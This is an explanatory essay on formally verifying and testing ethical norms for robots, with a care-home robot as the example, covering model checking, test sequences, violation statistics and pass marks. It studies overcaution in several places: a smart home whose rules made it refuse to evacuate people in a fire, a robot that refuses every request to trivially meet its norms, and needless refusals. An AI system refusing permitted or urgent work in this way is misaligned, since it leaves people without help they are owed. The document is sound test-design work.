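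Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one of the test cases, an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its options are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available.

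A robot can still do badly even when a proof about its individual choices holds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* uses a model checker to examine a version of Winfield's simulation layer. The checker gave the layer four actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, for 2¹⁶ (65,536) cases in total. It proved that the layer selects an action that lets a person fall into a hole only if every other action does too.

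The researchers also ran the layer in a simulated grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards it. One of them fell into the hole about 72% of the time. The robot first moved to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and that person. No later move could save her, so her fall didn't contradict the proof. The researchers acknowledge that their layer cannot foresee when an action will leave only unethical options, and cannot distinguish contexts.

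Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, dealt with the second limit. They modelled a smart home whose values change between contexts such as day, night and fire, and proved this formula for every possible sequence of context changes:

```
always (believes fire → eventually evacuate)
```

The time a proof takes can grow very quickly. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues checked a module that decided where a Nao robot should walk.

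| Plans to choose between | States explored | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3, with any inputs | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3, with consistent inputs | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" here means, for example, that if plan 1 is safer than plan 2 and plan 2 is safer than plan 3, then plan 1 is safer than plan 3. The proof does not apply if the robot's calculations break this assumption, so the researchers point to a method for generating a monitor that detects when they do.

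They also had to translate the module from Python before checking it, so their proof applies only to the translation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends writing the agent in a language that the same checker can read directly. The checker then examines the robot's actual code before the robot runs it, so checking doesn't slow the robot down.

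### What the proofs assume

For N1, the formula to prove would be:

```
always (believes visitor-present → not name-medicine)
```

If the camera misses a resident's son, the robot can name her tablet in front of him without violating this formula. All these proofs take the agent's beliefs as given. Bremner and colleagues got everyone's position from four cameras and reflective markers, and Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues assumed that something outside the agent gathers the facts that identify a context. Bremner and colleagues write that a proof can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

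Dennis and Fisher's 2018 paper explains that the 2016 system also assumes normal operation is ethical by default, and uses ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. This doesn't suit N1, because a robot can break N1 while answering an ordinary question, so the care home's module has to check every plan.

### Whose answer counts as correct

A tester needs to know the right answer before running a test. That answer could come from the written rules, from the judgement of the people who live with the robot, or from ethical theory, and researchers disagree about how far to trust each.

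Written rules are the easiest to use, because a program can apply them to thousands of cases. The consistency checks described earlier can also show whether the rules conflict. But rules can be consistent and still wrong, as Dennis and Fisher found with another version of their smart home. This version followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means to a good end. The developers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, so the doctrine would forbid turning on the lights to keep people safe.

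When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. That made a small harm the means of saving everyone, so the home ruled out the evacuation. The developers hadn't foreseen this, even though they had written the model themselves. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having stakeholders approve the rules is not enough. They recommend also checking scenarios in which the right answer is clear, such as "in a fire, the home always evacuates".

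People's judgement is the natural standard for whether a norm exists, but they may agree on few norms. Malle and colleagues found that the most common norm for a scene had a prevalence of 94%, and the eighth most common only 21%. People recognise more norms than they volunteer, so instead of asking residents to list norms, a tester would do better to show them a recording of the robot and ask whether it behaved acceptably. The tester can learn from their answers whether the robot fits into the home, but not whether the home's norms are good.

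Ethics experts can challenge a bad norm, but they first have to agree on a principle. Krarup and colleagues apply their three tests to a trolley problem in which someone can pull a lever, killing one person instead of five. "Best outcome" permits only pulling the lever, "no caused harm" permits only doing nothing, and "no bad action" permits both.

It seems sensible to use each standard where it works best. The written rules can supply the expected results for automated tests. Residents and staff can judge a sample of recordings without knowing what the rules require. If most of them object to something the rules allow, a norm is probably missing. Ethicists can help most with norm conflicts, where the rules give no answer. If residents are evenly divided, the expected result could be that the robot asks before acting.

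### A test plan for the care home

N1 to N3 depend on four facts: whether a visitor is present, whether the robot found the door closed, whether an alarm is sounding, and whether a promise is pending. Suppose nobody has answered the door and the robot has five possible actions: name a medicine, open a door, enter a room, take on an errand, or drive back to the resident it made the promise to.

```
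contexts:              2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16
single-step cases:     16 × 5 = 80
three-step sequences:  16 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2,000
```

The tester runs each case through the plan-checking program and compares the result with the written rules. A computer can run all 2,000 sequences quickly, so the tester doesn't need to choose among them.

In the 80 single-step cases, the robot can break only N1, by naming a medicine in one of the eight contexts with a visitor. It can't get through a closed door in one step, and the promise isn't due yet. The sequences can reveal two faults that these cases miss.

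- **Opening a door and driving in.** The checker accepts this plan if the author made the mistake, described earlier, of writing N3 with "door-closed" instead of "found-closed".
- **Turning back too late.** Suppose the promise is due at the end of the third step. The drive back normally takes one step, but takes two after an errand. Of the 125 sequences in each context, 64 contain no drive back. Another 11 contain one but don't get the robot there in time, for example when it takes the errand, names a tablet in private and then drives back.

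A promise is pending in eight contexts, and 75 sequences in each break N2, which makes 600 of the 2,000 sequences. An impossible action, such as entering through a closed door, counts as a wasted step. A checker that looks only at the next action would miss all 600.

Testing three-step sequences won't reveal a trap that takes six steps to develop. A computer can still check all 250,000 six-step sequences, but adding facts and actions soon makes the number too large. The tester then has to use random samples or a model checker.

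So far the tester has typed in the facts. The next stage uses the whole robot, with an actor as the visitor and a real door. The tester sets a goal, and the robot chooses its own actions. Nobody could stage 2,000 sequences this way, so the tester should concentrate on situations where the robot could break a norm.

A log helps explain the results. At each update, Bremner and colleagues' robot recorded its beliefs, the rule it applied and the alternatives it compared. Suppose the care-home robot names a tablet in front of a visitor. If "visitor-present" is missing from the log, perception failed; otherwise, the decision module failed. The log can also show when a robot passed a test by luck, for example by staying silent because its speech program had crashed.

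### Changing things during a run

In the 2,000 sequences, only the robot's actions change the situation. The tester can also switch one of the four facts after the first or second step, which gives eight variations of each sequence, or 16,000 cases. In one of them, the alarm stops after the robot has opened the door but before it goes in, so N3 applies again and the robot should stay out. On the physical robot, the actor can walk in just as the robot starts to name a tablet, which tests how quickly it stops.

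To test recovery from losing a component, the tester can stop the arm program while the robot is holding a resident's walking frame. The robot passes if it gets the frame back to her or calls a nurse. The tester should also install a program with an undeclared effect, such as the one that shows prescriptions on the screen, and check that the robot doesn't use it until someone has described what it does.

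Reversing a rule, as *LUDIUS* does, shows whether the robot uses the rules it is given. For example, a tester could add a rule that the robot should enter a deaf resident's room without waiting for an answer. If the robot still waits at her door, it is probably following a habit instead of the new rule.

Any lasting change to the norms or components requires running the tests again. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system learning its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report preferences that conflict with standard ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) likewise proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

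### What a clean record shows

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be:

```
0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049
```

A robot that violates its norms in 1% or more of runs would complete 300 runs without a violation less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say, after 300 clean runs, that the violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

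Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the norm applies. If residents ask about their medicine in front of visitors six times a week, a 1% rate means about three disclosures a year.

The calculation is easy to misuse. If the robot's software always responds the same way to the same input, repeating one scenario 300 times provides little more evidence than running it once. The tester also has to count runs separately for each norm. If the robot could have broken N1 in only 60 of the 300 runs, the limit for N1 is about 5%. After the developers correct a fault, the tester needs new runs, because the fix may work only in the scenario that failed. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, so runs with one actor in a bright room provide little evidence about a dim lounge with six visitors.

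### Why refusing everything must fail

A robot that refuses every request never names a medicine or enters a room. If it also refuses to make promises, it never breaks N2. Such a robot follows all three norms perfectly but does nothing useful.

The tester therefore has to score compliance and success separately, as *MoralityGym* does. Suppose residents make 100 requests, and the robot can fulfil 80 of them without breaking a norm. The table uses invented figures to compare three robots.

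| Robot | Requests without a violation | Goals reached | Average of the two | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Ignores its norms | 65 | 100 | 82.5 | 0 |
| Follows its norms | 100 | 76 | 88 | 4 |

On average score, the robot that ignores its norms looks almost as good as the one that follows them, even though it violated norms in 35 requests. Separate scores show the difference. They also prevent a problem in some *NormAct* tasks, where a planner could comply with the norms by doing nothing.

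The robot should refuse the 20 requests that have no permitted plan. The tester should identify these requests before the test, because a request may have a permitted plan that isn't obvious, such as moving somewhere private to answer a question about medicine.

Some needless refusals are also worse than others. A resident who doesn't get a blanket can ask a nurse, but the smart home that refused to evacuate left people in a fire. The care home should therefore set a much stricter limit on needless refusals for requests for help than for ordinary errands.

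### When to call the robot ready

The home should set the pass marks before testing starts, so that nobody can lower them to suit the results. These would be a reasonable start:

| Check | Pass mark | If the robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the decision module | Each norm holds for every combination of beliefs | Use the counterexample to correct the module or the norm |
| Three-step sequences | Every verdict matches the written rules | Look for facts that change too soon or persist too long |
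| Changes during a run | No violation, and the robot finishes, replans or calls staff | Correct the delay or the recovery procedure |
| Whole robot | No violation in 300 new runs for each norm | Find the cause in the log and restart the count |
| Refusals | Needless refusals stay below the home's limits | Look for a norm whose context is too broad |
| Recordings | Most residents and staff accept what the robot did | Add an exception or a missing norm |

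Some robots will never pass these tests. If developers cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues advise them to conclude that the project is infeasible. For example, a robot that can't reliably detect visitors can't follow N1 while naming medicines aloud, though the home could still use it to carry laundry.

Standards give only limited help in setting pass marks for these tests. Calinescu and colleagues cite the 2023 edition of BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. It can help developers identify possible harms, but the home still has to decide how many disclosures of a resident's medicine are too many. Bremner and colleagues refer to a transparency standard, then in development, which the engineering association IEEE has since published as IEEE 7001. Transparency makes violations easier to investigate but does not by itself prevent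 them.

### From the laboratory to the care home

Demonstrations on physical robots have been small. Bremner and colleagues used an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres and reported one representative trial for each of their five experiments. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* sets out nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, but its proof of concept on a physical robot used only one. The rules leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming, so someone would have to test that programming separately. Neither study followed a robot through weeks of ordinary work, so neither shows how often a robot would violate its norms in a care home.

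A robot that passes the tests could start with a supervised trial, in which a staff member can stop it at any time. The home should record every occasion on which a norm applies, as well as every violation, because a month without complaints is weak evidence of compliance if residents asked about their medicine in front of visitors only twice. Even at six such questions a week, collecting 300 occasions for N1 would take 50 weeks. Staged tests can provide as many in a few days, though with actors in place of the residents' families.
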